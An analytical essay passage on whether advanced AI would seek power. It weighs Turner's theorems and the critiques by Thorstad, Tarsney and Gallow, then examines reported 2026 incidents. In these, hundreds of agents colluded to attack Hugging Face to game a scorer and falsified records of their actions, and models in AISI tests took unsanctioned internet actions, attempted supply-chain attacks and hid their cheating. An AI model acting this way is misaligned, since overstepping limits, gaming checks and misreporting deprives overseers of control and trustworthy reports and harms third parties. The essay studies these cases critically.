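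One reply is that a system could reconsider its goals and keep them. To judge whether paperclips are worth making, the paperclip maker needs a standard, and its only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand every book on ethics and use them only to predict what people will do, much as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act morally. If they are right, the orthogonality thesis fails for sufficiently intelligent systems, but philosophers still disagree about this.

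The first premise may also require less than Müller and Cannon suppose. A system that planned, persuaded and invented much better than people might escape their control without evaluating whether its goal was worthwhile. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't attribute this to superintelligence. Their objection is strong only if reflection reliably improves a system's goals, which nobody has shown.

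### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. For example, if a robot lets someone switch it off, the only possible outcome is that it stays off. If it stays on, it can choose among three outcomes, such as cleaning the kitchen, watering the plants or sorting the post.

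Suppose the robot's goal gives the four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and being off gets the highest value in six of them. One of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of the possible goals. If the robot had 99 things it could do while on, staying on would be optimal for 99 percent.

The theorem covers more complicated cases, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Suppose the futures available after choice A include a copy of those available after choice B, differing only in the names of the states. Then, whatever rewards the states start with, at least as many ways of swapping those rewards between states favour A as favour B.

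Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many possible goals. Suppose a robot can either be switched off or stay on and choose among three outcomes, and the value of each outcome, including being off, is a random number between 0 and 1. Being off has an average value of 0.5 and the best of the three outcomes averages 0.75, so the robot has more power if it stays on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

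### What the theorem assumes

The three-quarters figure in the example comes from counting every order of values equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. They might train the robot for months to switch off whenever someone asks. Thorstad makes this point with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he had an even chance of becoming one. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

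The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the robot still has three things to do outside it, Dreamland contains the best outcome for three quarters of the possible goals. By the same reasoning, most robots would now choose to enter it.

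Hardly anyone would trust this as a safety measure. A sensible agent would notice that all the dreams are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, even when there is only one off state. A defender of the theorem could answer that an agent has almost no influence on the world while it is dreaming or switched off, so any agent that wants to change the world should avoid both. That seems right, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

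The theorem also assumes agents that behave optimally and can observe everything relevant. Turner and colleagues cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to a range of less capable decision-makers. They can show the same tendency if changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

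Turner later expressed stronger reservations in an online discussion. He agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided, and wrote that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards goals they represent internally. But a system that developers train with a reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal, just as a child who gets sweets for practising the piano may come to love music rather than practise only for the sweets.

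### Power for an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by dropping the assumptions about rewards. His agents can rank final outcomes in any way, and they choose the option with the best result on average. He defines an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. He assumes we know nothing about an agent's goals, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

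If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first, because it can't do worse there and may do better. If the first position also improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can always do nothing, which has much the same effect as being off. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

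Real choices usually open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have one of two powers. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of a third each. A *boost* lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An easy-to-please agent is satisfied with any outcome except one, while a hard-to-please agent is satisfied with only one. The table gives each agent's chance of being satisfied.

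| Agent | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100 percent | 83 percent |
| Hard to please | 33 percent | 50 percent |

The easy-to-please agent should choose the veto and the hard-to-please agent the boost. We can't tell which power an agent will seek until we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

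An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Almost every agent would find this attractive, but whether it should try depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose a successful bid for power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed bid is worth 0, and not trying is worth 0.2. The agent should try if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If not trying is worth 0.9, it should try only if its chance is above 90 percent. Agents that do well under human control therefore have less reason to overthrow it. And in a world with many strong rivals, where near-absolute power is out of reach, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

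Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they are so accommodating that any of them could dictate the order. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want incompatible things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's, and this is the case that people who worry about AI have in mind.

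### Gallow's weaker version

In his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also asks what we can predict about an agent whose desires are random. He accepts for the sake of argument that the desires are random, but notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task.

He finds that agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. As an example of the first, suppose someone offers an agent tea, coffee or a coin toss to decide between them. The coin toss is never the best choice unless the agent likes both drinks equally.

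These tendencies support part of Bostrom's list, but they fall well short of a general drive to control people. Removing humanity from power might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. A real tendency can also have little effect. Suppose an agent has 1,000 harmless plans and one dangerous plan, and random desires make the dangerous plan three times as likely as each of the others. The agent would choose the dangerous plan only about 0.3 percent of the time. With only one harmless plan, it would choose the dangerous one 75 percent of the time. The tendencies Gallow describes aren't enough on their own to show which case is closer to reality.

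### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to nearly every agent, it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it, or that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him reach many of his goals. He is glad to draw a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

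An agent usually cares about more than one thing, and an action that advances one goal may set back another by more. A system that would gain 10 units of value from taking over a hospital's computers, but lose 1,000 because of the harm to patients, would leave the computers alone. If faulty training made it count the harm as only 5, it would take them over. Some misalignment is harmless, such as caring slightly too much about green tea. An argument that misaligned systems will be dangerous therefore has to show that they would care far too little about what happens to people, or so much about something else that it outweighed everything people might suffer.

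There are reasons to think training could go this badly wrong. Developers often reward something that only approximates what they want. One program meant to keep tomatoes watered was rewarded for seeing no dry ones, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and so gives everyone tumours to test drugs. A program can also learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One that practised opening chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

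Thorstad replies that the real examples come from very simple programs, and that a capable system wouldn't misunderstand its instructions so badly. He gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, and explained that the purpose of curing cancer was to reduce suffering and save lives. He takes this as evidence that language models recognise when people don't want them to pursue a goal by any means.

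The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the norm, but only weak evidence that it would follow one. The plan was hypothetical, so the model gave up nothing by answering correctly. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so we would expect the same answer from a model that cared about patients and from one that had only learned what to say. To tell the two apart, we have to see what a system does when following a norm it recognises would keep it from reaching its goal.

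### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents a computer security test. The agents were supposed to work separately and use only a specified method for each task, but that method often couldn't work. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents' main motive was to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

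The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. They expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o couldn't test this kind of case, because the agents made the right moral judgement and then acted against it.

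The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues had so many records that they needed AI to analyse them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents involved. They found no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule this out. They also didn't study how training had produced the behaviour. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

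Later that month, agents also overstepped their limits in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 122 attempts at two security challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, but none succeeded and AISI knows of no resulting harm. OpenAI attributes two of the 19 to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another company's models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on a software-sharing site and tried to get the maintainer of a program there to cooperate with it. AISI is uncertain how far the model realised that it was dealing with a real person, so this case is weaker evidence than the first about whether agents knowingly break rules.

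### Power or overreach?

A system overreaches if it exceeds its authority in order to finish a task someone gave it. It seeks power if it tries to gain influence that it could also use for other purposes. A student who breaks into an office to find out how a teacher marks an exam is overreaching. A student who also copies the keys, in case they are useful next year, is closer to seeking power.

The incidents look mostly like overreach. According to IT Brief UK, AISI says its agent acted as it did because it was persistently pursuing its objective. At Hugging Face, activity fell sharply once many of the agents had finished running and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. Some agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances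 of passing so that the others could learn from the results. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, although many of those agents had little left to lose.

But the break-in also resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Agents with many different tasks arrived at the same intermediate aims, which were to communicate, gain wider access, share tools and control what the scorer would see. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited helpers. These aims appear to have been instrumental, meaning that the agents pursued them as a means to something else. The break-in is a limited test of the prediction, though, because all the agents wanted to pass the same kind of examination, so their final goals were much alike.

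In Thorstad's terms, the incident is evidence that AI agents sometimes pursue power because it is useful, even when they recognise a reason not to, but not that they pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that the agents wanted lasting control over people. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators, nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we will get.

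The distinction between overreach and power-seeking may also depend on the length of the task. An agent that needs access for an afternoon has no use for it the next day, but one whose task lasts for years, and whose supervisors might interrupt it at any time, would have a reason to keep its access throughout and to prevent interruptions. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise stress that whether resources or continued operation help a system depends on the system and its constraints.

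### Does overreach grow with capability?

The clearest sign that capable systems with goals seek power comes from AISI's simulations. In them, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned attacks through software that other people rely on. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks of this kind and created fake identities.

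OpenAI's own tests showed the opposite. In one, according to Socket, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace and browsing tests.

Both sets of results could be correct. A company can train a model to respect limits in the situations it thought to test, and an outside tester may find others where the model does not. If a test counts only completed attacks, its result depends on skill as well as inclination. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt an attack in 30 percent of runs, but the older one succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts and the newer one in 90 percent. The older model would complete an attack in 6 percent of runs and the newer one in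 27 percent, even though they were equally inclined to attack.

In another set of tests, AISI counted how often models broke the rules of security tasks, and found no steady rise across generations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, were 9.1 and 7.8 percent. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 475 runs. If the other two OpenAI models had a similar number, chance could explain the differences between the three. AISI adds that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

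So it isn't clear that more capable models overreach more often, but they can do more damage when they do. If a new model overreached half as often as the old one but caused ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage would be five times as great. Longer tasks also create more opportunities to overreach. An agent with a 1 percent chance of overreaching in any given hour would do so at least once in about 8 percent of eight-hour tasks and about 63 percent of 100-hour tasks.
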